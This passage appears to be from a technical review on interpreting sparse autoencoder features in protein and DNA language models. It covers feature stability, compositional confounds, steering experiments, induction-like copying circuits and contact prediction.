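Each SAE feature has a single direction, but a model may need several directions to represent one concept. In language models, for example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction is enough to identify the day.

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) describes a more complicated case, the evolutionary relationships between bacteria. The researchers took more than 2,400 species from a public database that places them on an evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects the number of mutations separating them in 120 genes.

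For each species, the researchers ran randomly chosen stretches of 4,000 bases, covering about 5% of the genome, through Evo 2. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch to get one vector per species. The random choice matters because related species have similar genes. If the researchers had used the same gene from every species, similar inputs would have produced similar activations even if the model represented nothing about relatedness.

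They then measured distance along the surface on which the species' vectors lie. This can differ greatly from straight-line distance, just as a flight between two cities is longer than a tunnel through the Earth. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected all the species, and found the shortest path through these links:

$$d(a,b) = \min_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b} \; \sum_{\text{steps } (u,v)} \arccos \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

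Each term is the angle between the vectors of two neighbouring species. The path length $d$ rose roughly in proportion to the distance on the evolutionary tree, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

To find a flatter description, the researchers also trained a projection into 10 dimensions in which the angle between two species would directly reflect their evolutionary distance. The predicted and real distances had a correlation of 0.98, and the 10 dimensions contained about 70% of the variation between species. When they left whole branches of the tree out of training, the correlation for the omitted species was about 0.9. The surface is therefore only moderately curved. The larger problem for matching a feature to relatedness is that relatedness takes about ten dimensions and a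 feature has only one.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent such a surface in two ways. It can use a small group of features whose directions together span the whole surface, much as latitude and longitude do for a map, or many features that each fire on one patch. Neither kind of feature is likely to match a label. Features in the small group act as coordinates, which a taxonomy doesn't list. A feature that fires on one patch might include half of one bacterial order and a third of another, so it would score poorly for both.

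Goodfire writes that SAEs don't capture surfaces like this one well, but it didn't test an SAE on these vectors. Its method also needed the evolutionary tree from the start, so it can only confirm a surface that researchers already suspect. To find unknown surfaces, Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of features that belong together.

### Dead, always-on and unstable features

Some unmatched features are artifacts of the SAE and carry no information about biology. A dead feature never fires, so it can't match anything, but it lowers the match rate if researchers count it. Kendiukhov's SAEs for Geneformer had between zero dead features (layer 0) and 70 of 4,608 (layer 16). Over all 18 layers, only 0.5% were dead, and his annotation rate already excludes them. An always-on feature fires at nearly every position, so its precision for any concept is close to the concept's base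 rate. Researchers can find both kinds by counting how often each feature fires.

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed, and a different seed can produce different features. Features that are unstable in this way are harder to recognise. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired up the features and counted one as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). With nine SAEs trained on the language model Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

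In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, the share that rarely reappeared fell to about 8% and then levelled off. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested SAEs with only 15 features each.

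| Language model | Features in the SAE | Average share that reappears in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |

The studies differ in more than dictionary size. For instance, Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser rule for matching features. But Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they enlarged the dictionary for a single model, so the trend in the table is probably real.

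Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had few features that almost never reappeared (under 1%), but they reconstructed activations less accurately than most of the TopK SAEs. Simon and Zou used ReLU SAEs for ESM-2, while the main SAEs for Evo 2 and ESMC use BatchTopK and TopK, respectively. If the GPT-2 results carry over, instability is a bigger concern for the Evo 2 and ESMC SAEs than for the ESM-2 ones.

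An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though their directions differ. They reproduced this with synthetic data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the SAEs recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the plane, but each run divided it differently, and a typical feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. A surface like Evo 2's evolutionary tree could easily produce unstable features in the same way.

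In GPT-2, removing the unstable features changed the model's error only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features increased it much more. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is stable. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well when it would fire, but its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of those features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

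There is much less evidence from biology. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that 21% of features reappeared across three seeds, but that model reads patients' medical histories, not DNA or proteins. *SAE-RNA* lists stability as something still to test. Judging by the results from language models, instability probably isn't the main reason that 80% of the small ESM-2's features match no annotation, because its SAEs are fairly small and of the more stable type. It could explain a larger share of the unmatched features in a TopK SAE with 100,000 features. Training a second SAE would test this directly, and it's worth doing before anyone spends months on a single unmatched feature.

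### Composition, species and sampling

A feature can activate reliably and still reflect only general statistics of the sequence. The simplest examples are the features for single DNA letters that Guan and colleagues found in HyenaDNA. Similarly, some ESMC features are described as compositional bias, meaning stretches unusually rich in a few amino acids. Such features have an obvious meaning, but databases of genes and domains have few entries for them.

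A feature may also reflect the species a sequence comes from. Goodfire could predict a species' position in the 10-dimensional projection from how often combinations of up to four letters occur in its genome, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore distinguish species partly by these frequencies. A feature that responded to them would activate on many unrelated genes without matching any of them.

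Sampling bias can produce a feature that reflects how researchers collected the data. Suppose a training set contains thousands of nearly identical proteins from one heavily studied bacterium. Giving them their own feature would lower the SAE's loss, but the feature would mainly reflect how often biologists sequence that bacterium. Setlur and colleagues guarded against this when choosing proteins to analyse by grouping Swiss-Prot sequences that were at least 30% identical and taking no more than one from each group.

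To test whether a feature responds to composition, one can scramble a sequence while keeping the frequencies of its short letter combinations, and check whether the feature still fires. Keeping only the single-letter frequencies is not enough, as we saw with the prophage classifiers. To test whether a feature tracks a species or a gene, one can run the model on the same gene from many species and on many genes from the same species. A species feature will fire on most genes of one genome, while a gene feature will fire on the same gene in most genomes.

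Sequence composition can itself have biological causes. Goodfire notes that fast-growing bacteria favour certain codons and that a cell's DNA repair machinery may affect the proportion of G and C in its genome. If a feature tracks composition, that explains why it has no label, but the composition may still need a biological explanation.

### Internal steps and undescribed biology

A feature may also represent an intermediate step in the model's calculation. For example, it could signal that the current stretch of sequence repeats an earlier one, so the model can copy the next letter. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces how two protein models detect such repeats. Researchers can test whether a feature plays this role by removing it and seeing which predictions change.

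Finally, a feature may mark a site, family or process that nobody has described, as Adams and colleagues suggest for some features that predict protein properties. Its firing pattern can't prove this, because every other cause listed here also produces features that match no annotation. Researchers have to rule out those causes first and then test the idea with an experiment.

### Features shared by ESM-2 and ESM-3

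If most unmatched features were accidents of training, few should have a counterpart in a different model. Steenwyk's preprint *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, which has not been peer reviewed, compared SAE features from two models. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 takes only sequences as input, while ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, can also take the protein's structure, encoded as a series of tokens.

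Steenwyk found that the models shared 78% of features, compared with the 14.2% expected by chance, based on a permuted comparison. If 14.2% of the features without a real match still matched by chance, the true share is about 74%, since $(0.78 - 0.142)/(1 - 0.142) \approx 0.74$.

The shared features were also much more informative about known functional sites, with an AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.661 for the rest. AUROC is the ranking score also used for the Evo 2 exon probe, and guessing would give 0.5.

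These results suggest that most unmatched features are reproducible. If only about 20% of features match an annotation, as in the small ESM-2, and 78% are shared across models, then at least 58% of all features are shared but unmatched. A feature that appears in only one model is less likely to concern a known functional site, so it makes sense to study the shared ones first.

But a shared feature doesn't have to be biologically interesting. Both models learned from large, overlapping collections of natural proteins, so both could have features for composition, species or over-sampled families. The models also have separate activation spaces, so one can't compare feature directions, as Paulo and Belrose did, and has to compare where the features fire instead. The resulting matches may be loose. Steenwyk reports correlations of 0.54 for the ESM-3 features that respond most to structure tokens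 and 0.45 for those that structure doesn't affect, and two features with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance.

The remaining 22% are just as hard to interpret, because they could reflect real differences between ESM-2 and ESM-3 or just unstable SAEs. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model, with the same matching rule, would help distinguish these explanations. These unmatched features may still have biological content despite their AUROC of 0.661, since the score counts only recorded functional sites. A feature for an undiscovered kind of site would score poorly whether or not both models had it.

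The results for structure tokens are also relevant to missing labels. The features that responded most to these tokens were linked to 134 Gene Ontology terms, compared with 29 for the features that structure didn't affect, and were more similar to ESM-2 features. Steenwyk concludes that structural input sharpens features that a sequence model learns anyway. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that local shape predicts where some ESM-2 features activate.

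### Using the labels during training

One way to get more matches is to give the labels to the SAE. *ProtSAE* reserves one feature for each concept on a list and leaves the rest free. For concept $i$, a predictor estimates from the activation $x$ how likely the concept is to apply:

$$\pi_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction $w_i$ so that these probabilities agree with the database. The reserved feature then uses the same direction to decide how strongly to fire. The error in copying the activations can rescale this direction but can't turn it. Wherever $\pi_i$ exceeds 0.5, ProtSAE also raises the feature's strength to at least the average of the free features, so the feature has to contribute to the copy. A further term in the loss makes the directions respect logical relations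 in the Gene Ontology, for example that one function is a special case of another.

On 15 Gene Ontology terms, ProtSAE's best features had clearly higher F1 scores than those of ordinary SAEs trained on the largest ESM-2. Much of this advantage comes from training the reserved features to agree with the labels, so a match mostly shows that the training worked. Testing on held-out proteins rules out simple memorisation, but the features were still trained to match the labels.

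It is fairer to compare ProtSAE with a linear probe, which also learns its direction from labels. In predicting protein functions, ProtSAE scored 0.579 on a protein-level version of F1, compared with 0.537 for the probe and 0.444 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The probe had a larger area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.522 compared with 0.487 for ProtSAE. ProtSAE therefore performs about as well as a probe, which is expected because it contains one.

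In one ProtSAE experiment, letting the reconstruction error also change the reserved directions improved reconstruction slightly but made predictions of function much worse. The directions that best predict the labels are apparently not the ones that best reconstruct the activations, so training an ordinary SAE, which uses no labels, would do little to favor them.

ProtSAE is still useful for studying or changing a known concept in a protein model. But we can't use it to measure what share of a model's features correspond to known biology, and its free features may match no annotation for the same reasons as before.

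### Signs and tests

Researchers can start with the quickest tests of why a feature matches no annotation. Counting how often the feature fires and searching more databases take little time, retraining an SAE takes longer, and a laboratory experiment may take months.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The database lacks the label | Fires on the same kind of site or shape in many proteins | Search other databases and compare structures |
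| The feature is finer or coarser than the label | High precision with low recall, or the reverse | Score broader labels, groups of similar features and SAEs of other sizes |
| The concept needs several directions | Fires on one part of a continuous range, with similar features on neighbouring parts | Analyse the features as a group |
| The SAE produced an artefact | Never fires, fires everywhere or disappears after retraining | Count how often it fires and retrain with new seeds |
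| The feature tracks composition, species or sampling | Firing follows letter frequencies or one group of organisms | Scramble sequences but keep short combinations, and compare genes across species |
| The feature serves the model's own prediction | Firing depends on context, such as an earlier copy of the same stretch | Remove the feature and see which predictions change |
| The feature marks undescribed biology | Reappears after retraining, and none of the other causes explains it | Predict something new from the feature and check it in the laboratory |

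## Whether the model uses a feature, and features that serve only its own prediction

A match shows that a feature fires where a database records a concept. We need four premises to conclude from this that the model has learned the concept and uses it to make predictions.

1. The match holds on sequences that researchers did not use to find it.
2. The match depends on weights that the model learned in training.
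3. Simple composition, such as a surplus of one letter, does not explain where the feature fires.
4. Changing the feature changes the model's predictions in the way the concept would lead one to expect.

A feature could satisfy the first three and still have no effect on anything the model predicts.

### New data and hidden positions

The evidence on new data is mixed. Simon and Zou's matches passed a retest on held-out proteins, but the prophage feature in Evo 2 failed in some of the 80 new genomes.

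Another gap matters more for whether ESM-2 uses a feature. Simon and Zou computed their features only at unmasked residues, but ESM-2 learned by predicting masked ones. They leave open what the activations at masked positions represent. A kinase feature might activate on the unmasked residues of a kinase but not at the masked position where ESM-2 predicts an amino acid.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

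To test whether the matches depend on training, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices. This kept the architecture and the weight values but removed everything the model had learned. They ran the same proteins through the shuffled model, trained new SAEs on its activations, and scored the features of the best SAE for each layer as before. None of these features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They tried 6 settings per layer for the shuffled model and 20 for the real one, which is far too small a difference to explain the result.

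The SAEs on the shuffled network did have hundreds of features that closely tracked single amino acids. The network starts by replacing each letter with a fixed vector, and the vectors for glycine and valine still differ after shuffling. An SAE can pick up that difference as long as the random layers preserve some of it. Such features rarely come close to matching a concept. For example, a cysteine feature fires on both ends of every disulfide bond, but if only a quarter of cysteines carry that label, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4.

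Results from language models are less reassuring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described 100 features from each SAE and used its descriptions to judge which words in new passages activated each feature. In many settings it did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Its performance fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

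In the trained models, though, features in deeper layers fired on a wider variety of words, while in the random networks features at every depth mostly fired on one word or a few.

The two studies are consistent because their tests reward different things. One rewards accurate descriptions, so a trivial feature scores high when it is described as "fires on the word *cat*". The other rewards matches to Swiss-Prot, which has no entry for a single amino acid, so an equally trivial protein feature gets no credit. The shuffled-weight control therefore supports the database matches in ESM-2, but it doesn't test written descriptions, such as the 16,384 for ESMC, which would need their own control. It also doesn't cover concepts that differ in simple statistics. For example, classifiers using an untrained Evo 2 could tell phage DNA from bacterial DNA well above chance.

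One can also keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their firing patterns at random values and compared these SAEs with ordinary ones on language models.

| Test | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
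| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On synthetic data with known features, three of the four kinds of SAE tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. In biology, only 1.1% of the features in Lu and colleagues' untrained dictionary received labels, so features seem less likely to get a database label by chance than a good description. But in steering experiments, changing a random feature may work as well as changing a meaningful one, as the last row of the table shows.

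### Composition after training

A network can also learn simple statistics from training, so a feature's match to known biology may reflect only sequence composition even if the match disappears when the weights are shuffled. For example, the human coding feature in Evo 2 might respond only to a pattern that repeats every three bases.

A simple predictor that uses only nearby letters would test this, as it would for Evo 2's helix and sheet features. If the predictor's F1 is as high as the feature's, the match gives no reason to think that the model represents more than the letters. This is not a problem when the concept is defined by composition, since a feature for proline-rich stretches should respond to a surplus of proline.

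### Information that the model never reads

Even a match that passes all of these tests may concern information that later layers ignore. Suppose that a model's last step multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $U$ to get a score for each of the 20 amino acids. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i d_i$ from $x$, so the scores change by

$$\Delta = -f_i\, U d_i .$$

If $U d_i = 0$, the feature has no effect on the output, no matter how strongly it fires or how well it matches a concept. A matrix that turns 320 numbers into 20 maps at least 300 dimensions to zero, so many such features could exist. Real models have a more complicated last step, and a feature in an early layer can also affect the output through later layers, but each of those layers also responds to only some directions.

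A model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use, because that information correlates with something useful. For example, proteins from microbes that live in hot places tend to contain more of certain charged amino acids. A protein model has to track which amino acids a sequence favours, since this helps it fill in hidden letters. A probe could then read the microbe's preferred temperature from the activations, although no step of the model's calculation uses temperature.

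*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) separates what makes a feature fire from what the feature adds to the activation when it fires. Lists of strongly activating examples and comparisons with a database concern only what makes it fire. To study what features add in language models, Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the output scores, which shows which words the feature promotes. By their thresholds, about a quarter of the features in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 promoted a coherent group of words.

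They checked these calculations by removing each feature in turn on the text that activated it most strongly. Removing a feature that promoted a coherent group of words changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For features of the same size without such a group, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. Some of these other features may affect which positions the next layer's attention connects, which a list of words would not show. The output calculation should be even easier to interpret in a protein model, where it gives only 20 numbers per feature.

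### Steering one glycine

Simon and Zou tested whether features influence ESM-2's predictions, using a pattern that is easy to check. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three of the SAE's features fire on glycines in this kind of repeat. Simon and Zou gave the model the sequence MGPP?PP, where ? marks a hidden residue three places after the glycine.

They ran the sequence as far as the SAE's layer and split the activation at the glycine into the SAE's copy and the remaining error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. They then set the chosen features to a fixed strength, rebuilt the copy and added the error back. For one feature set to strength $c$, this gives

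$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i .$$

Including the error term ensures that only the feature's contribution changes. Without it, flaws in the SAE's reconstruction could also shift the prediction. The researchers left the activations at the other positions, including the hidden one, unchanged. They then ran the altered activation through ESM-2's remaining layers and compared the model's predicted probabilities for different values of $c$.

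As the steering strength increased, the probability of glycine rose both at the altered position and at the hidden residue three places later. In longer sequences the effect continued over several more repeats, growing weaker each time. Steering three general glycine features, chosen for comparison because of their high F1 for glycine, changed the prediction only at the altered position.

The experiment is convincing because it compares two sets of features that both fire on glycine. Only the periodic ones influenced a position three residues away, as their firing pattern would suggest. The result also shows that later layers use the features, since the effect had to travel from one position to another.

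Raising a feature tests whether it can influence a prediction, so this experiment doesn't show that ESM-2 needs these features to predict collagen. Testing that would require removing them while the model processes natural collagen sequences. Simon and Zou chose glycine repeats because success is easy to define there. It's much harder to say which amino acids should become more likely when one raises a feature for "ATP binding site", and they describe steering towards more complex concepts as still difficult.

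### Steering towards zinc fingers and changing drug-binding predictions

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, tried steering the same small ESM-2 toward a more complex concept, zinc fingers. They trained their own SAE and chose features that fired on most residues labelled as zinc fingers. Starting from a random sequence, they raised a feature's strength from $z$ to $az + b$, added back the SAE's error, and drew a new amino acid for every position from the model's altered predictions. They fed the new sequence back in, repeated this 100 times, and kept the sequence on which the feature was strongest. They did this for six lengths, five values of $a$ and six of $b$, which gave 180 sequences.

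A program that recognises known zinc fingers found 24 matches in sequences generated by steering two features together and 3 in those generated by steering only the best one. It found none in sequences from the unaltered model or from steering one or two random features. The matches were on average only 31% similar to known zinc fingers, so the model was probably not reproducing one it had memorised. The increase from 3 to 24 also suggests that no single feature in this SAE captures the whole concept.

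The random features are the right control, given Korznikov and colleagues' results. But keeping the sequence with the highest feature activation favours zinc fingers even if the feature only detects them and has no effect on predictions. This selection is probably too weak to produce 24 matches by itself. Selecting unsteered sequences with the same zinc-finger feature would show how much the selection contributes. Predicted structures of some steered sequences had two strands next to a helix, as a zinc finger does, but the predictions came from ESMFold, which uses a larger ESM-2, so they aren't independent evidence.

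*Hidden State Genomics* studied features of Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model, using stretches of human DNA that bind the cancer drug cisplatin and stretches that don't. The researchers built a network linking sequences to the features active in them and picked out features that were central for one group or the other. They then altered these features and passed the result to a classifier that predicts whether cisplatin binds.

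Features that suppressed the binding prediction could collapse the predictive signal, while features associated with binding had gradual effects that added up when several were present. One explanation is that a binding site needs several favourable signs and a single unfavourable one rules it out. Another is that strengthening a suppressive feature produced activations unlike any the classifier had learned from. Testing changes of the same size in random directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

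In this experiment, an added classifier predicted cisplatin binding, while Nucleotide Transformer itself only predicts hidden DNA. The interventions show that the features carry information about binding that a classifier can use. Testing whether Nucleotide Transformer uses the features would require measuring how the interventions change its predictions of hidden bases.

### How a protein model copies a repeat

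Some features that influence predictions represent a step in the model's procedure rather than a part of the protein. The best-studied procedure is copying. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Each head forms a query at one position, compares it with the keys at other positions, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best.

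*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains copying in language models with the sequence ABCAB, which should continue with C. An early attention head records at the first C that the previous letter was B. At the second B, another head, called an induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the probability that C comes next. Removing induction heads from a small model impairs its ability to learn from patterns in its input, so these heads affect its output.

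*Induction Meets Biology*, a study by Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, found a related mechanism in ESM-3 and in the 600-million-parameter ESMC. The researchers hid one residue in sequences where a segment occurs twice. Some sequences were natural proteins, and others were random strings of 200 amino acids with two copies of a short segment inserted. When the copies were identical, both models filled in the residue correctly more than 99% of the time, even in the random strings. Knowledge of protein families could not help with the random strings, so the models must have used the other copy. When the copies differed at up to half of their positions, accuracy was about 79%.

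This pair from the study shows how the mechanism works. The residue marked with a question mark is hidden.

```
RLRHQLSFYG?PFALG
KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG
```

In the early layers, some attention heads attend to positions a fixed number of places to the left or right. They give the hidden position information about its neighbours, such as the YG before it, and do the same for the V in the other copy. Neurons that respond to groups of interchangeable amino acids help when the copies are imperfect, since they can respond to both the R and the K that start the two segments. In the middle layers, induction heads use this context to attend from the hidden position to the V and copy it. Neurons in the final layers then adjust the probabilities of all 20 amino acids.

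To find the components involved, the researchers replaced every residue in the visible copy with a similar one, so that the V became an I, for example. They estimated how much each component's response to this change affected the prediction. They then kept only the most important components, gave all the others the values they have on the altered sequence, and measured what they call faithfulness:

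$$F = \frac{L_{\text{kept}} - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{altered}}} .$$

Each $L$ is the average log probability of the correct residue. If $L$ is −0.2 for the intact model, −3.2 on the altered sequences and −0.5 with only the selected components intact, $F$ is 0.9. About 14% of ESM-3's attention heads and other blocks were enough to give an $F$ above 0.85 on identical copies, and about 17% on imperfect ones. Of the 149 heads that mattered consistently for imperfect copies, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 attend more to particular amino acids, and 7 are induction heads.

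A feature for "the aligned residue in the other copy is valine" could be essential to the prediction in this example, yet no protein database has such a label. Swiss-Prot does label some repeats in natural proteins, so a feature that fires throughout a repeated segment might well match one of those labels. In ESM-3, however, the neurons that fired inside repeats often lowered the probability of the correct residue, which suggests that they limit copying. Someone who knew only where these neurons fire would probably have expected their removal to make copying worse.

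This account is better supported than most descriptions of a single feature because it rests on experiments that changed the models' components. However, it covers only sequences with exactly two copies, and only residues that the models predicted correctly. The researchers inferred the order of the steps from several measurements, and they call this interpretation plausible.

### A default answer for the first residue

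Another procedure depends on position. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, because the start codon encodes it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied how the smallest ESM-2 predicts this first residue. They hid the first residue of 500 proteins whose recorded sequences start with a different amino acid, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. It did the same for shuffled proteins and random strings.

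One attention head in the last layer accounts for most of this prediction. It attends to a special marker that precedes every sequence and adds a signal for methionine. A head in the first layer helps it detect that the hidden residue is the first in the sequence. The model predicted methionine in 50% of the test sequences with only the first-layer head active, and in 5% with only the last-layer head active. It predicted methionine in all of them when both heads were active and the first-layer head could influence the last-layer head.

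The signal for methionine has roughly constant strength, and other parts of the model can override it. When the researchers followed the hidden residue with a growing run of alanines, alanine became the top prediction once the run reached nine or ten. When they isolated the methionine circuit, it also predicted methionine 41% of the time at positions inside the protein, where the full model never did.

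This makes it harder to infer from a match that the model uses the concept. A feature that carried this signal could match a label for the initial methionine on new proteins, depend on training, and change the prediction as expected when removed, yet still only supply a default. Detecting this requires testing the feature where the concept and the shortcut give different answers, as Jedryszek and Crook did with proteins that start with another residue.

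### Stored patterns or physics

The evidence that protein models store patterns of co-evolution comes largely from contact prediction. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, considered three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts which residues touch. The model might have learned the physics of folding, stored a description of each protein family, or stored smaller patterns that link pairs of segments.

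They tested the physics explanation on proteins missing part of a domain, which cells sometimes make by splicing a gene's RNA differently. One recorded variant of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices. ESMFold predicted that the rest keeps almost exactly the same shape as in the complete protein (within 0.81 ångströms). This would expose water-repelling residues that the missing helices normally cover, so the real variant is more likely to unfold. The researchers found the same kind of error across 18 such variants, and AlphaFold2 made it too, but they had no laboratory structures to confirm that the variants unfold. ESM-2 is also more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which one wouldn't expect if it had learned physics.

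To extract the stored patterns, they changed each residue $i$ to each amino acid $a$ and recorded how the score of every amino acid $b$ at every other position $j$ changed:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = s_{j,b}(\text{sequence with } a \text{ at } i) - s_{j,b}(\text{original sequence}).$$

They called the result the categorical Jacobian. If the 400 values for a pair of positions are large, the prediction at one depends on the residue at the other, and the two probably touch. For each of 1,431 proteins, they ranked the predicted contacts between residues far apart in the sequence and kept the strongest, up to half the number of residues in the protein. On average, 80% of these were correct, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives. The values from ESM-2 also resembled those from the alignments, more closely for the larger versions of ESM-2 than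 for the smallest.

The next experiment tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. The researchers hid everything except two short segments that touch, then revealed residues next to them. For segments close together in the chain, about 16 extra residues on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts. Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing the same number of residues at random. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 residues were revealed on each side, but predicted the complete contact with 14. These results favour the explanation that ESM-2 stores pairs of segments, although the researchers can't exclude that it also recognises whole folds.

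A rough count shows that the explanation is feasible. Suppose there are 20,000 families of proteins with 256 residues each. Storing 400 numbers for every pair of positions in each family would take 261 billion parameters. If each residue touches four others and the model stores only those pairs, it needs about 4 billion parameters, close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much.

### Renaming the amino acids

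Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, challenge the idea that accurate contact predictions show that a model computes co-evolution. They renamed the amino acids consistently, for example by changing every valine to tryptophan and every glycine to lysine. This preserves all the statistical relationships in an alignment, so a conventional statistical model must predict the same contacts, and it does. The table shows the share of each model's original top predictions that remained after the most extensive renaming.

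| Model | Any amino acid can replace any other | Only similar amino acids replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of an alignment | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |

Larger versions of ESM-2 were more robust to exchanges between similar amino acids, but not to arbitrary exchanges. Unfamiliar input explains part of the collapse, but probably not all of it, because the sequences stopped becoming less likely under the model after the researchers had renamed about six amino acids, while the predicted contacts kept getting worse.

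These results rule out the idea that ESM-2 calculates co-evolution from scratch, regardless of the letters used. They are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which ESM-2 recognises familiar segments and retrieves what it has stored about them, because a renamed protein contains no familiar segments. The failure of MSA Transformer is more surprising, because that model receives a whole alignment and could in principle calculate the statistics from it.

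The test can't show whether the models have learned any physics. Renaming the amino acids produces a chemically different protein, which would fold differently if it folded at all, so a perfect physical model would also change its prediction.

If ESM-2 does store pairs of segments, many of its features may have no annotation to match. Databases include domains and sites because of what they do, but a segment that helps the model predict contacts may be only part of a domain, occur in several families and have no function of its own. The count above also implies about 10 million pairs of touching segments, far more than the 433 concepts Simon and Zou tested.

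Some of this information may not appear as a feature of a single residue. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) extracted contacts directly from attention weights, which connect pairs of positions. One could test whether a feature contributes to the stored patterns by removing it and recalculating the categorical Jacobian. Parsan and colleagues adapted this calculation to test whether an SAE's reconstruction of the activations preserves contact information.

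### What a single layer adds

To find features that belong to a procedure, it helps to know which layer produces them. Biohub's main SAE for ESMC decomposes the running total, to which each layer $\ell$ adds two outputs:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$'s attention heads and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP. Training an SAE on $m_\ell$ instead of $x_\ell$, as Biohub also did, leaves out everything that earlier layers added.

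The difference matters most for weak signals. Suppose the first layer adds a glycine signal of strength 5, which remains in the total, and the MLP in layer 20 adds a "second copy of a repeat" signal of strength 0.4. If the two directions are perpendicular, omitting glycine from the SAE's copy raises the squared error by 25, while omitting the repeat raises it by only 0.16. An SAE with a limited number of active features will represent glycine and may ignore the repeat. The output of layer 20's MLP doesn't contain the earlier glycine signal, and the repeat signal may be one of the largest there.

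*Induction Meets Biology* used this separation without an SAE. The researchers converted the running total after each layer into amino acid scores, and did the same for the separate outputs of the attention heads and MLPs. The running total shows the depth at which the correct residue becomes likely. Only the separate outputs show that induction heads raise that residue's score first, in the middle layers, and that MLPs contribute later.

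The features an SAE finds also depend on which output it is trained on. Biohub's SAEs for the MLPs of ESMC are well suited to finding what the neurons contribute, but they would miss the copying itself, because attention heads do that. An SAE trained on the attention output could capture it. In both cases, a feature shows what the layer added, and researchers still have to remove the feature to find out whether any later layer uses it.

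## From an unmatched feature to new biology

Only evidence from outside the model can show that a feature marks new biology. A feature can reappear after retraining, depend on the model's learned weights and influence its predictions without marking anything biologists would call a discovery. Published claims differ widely in how much outside evidence they have.

### Four grades of evidence

We can sort the evidence for a feature's prediction into four grades.

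1. **Another database has the label.** One database has no entry where the feature fires, but a second database does.
2. **Related sequences or structures support the prediction.** No database has the label, but a relative of the protein has a known site in the corresponding place.
3. **Existing measurements agree.** For example, mutations that someone has already made where the feature fires do more damage than mutations elsewhere.
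4. **A new laboratory experiment tests the prediction.** Researchers write down what the feature predicts and then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

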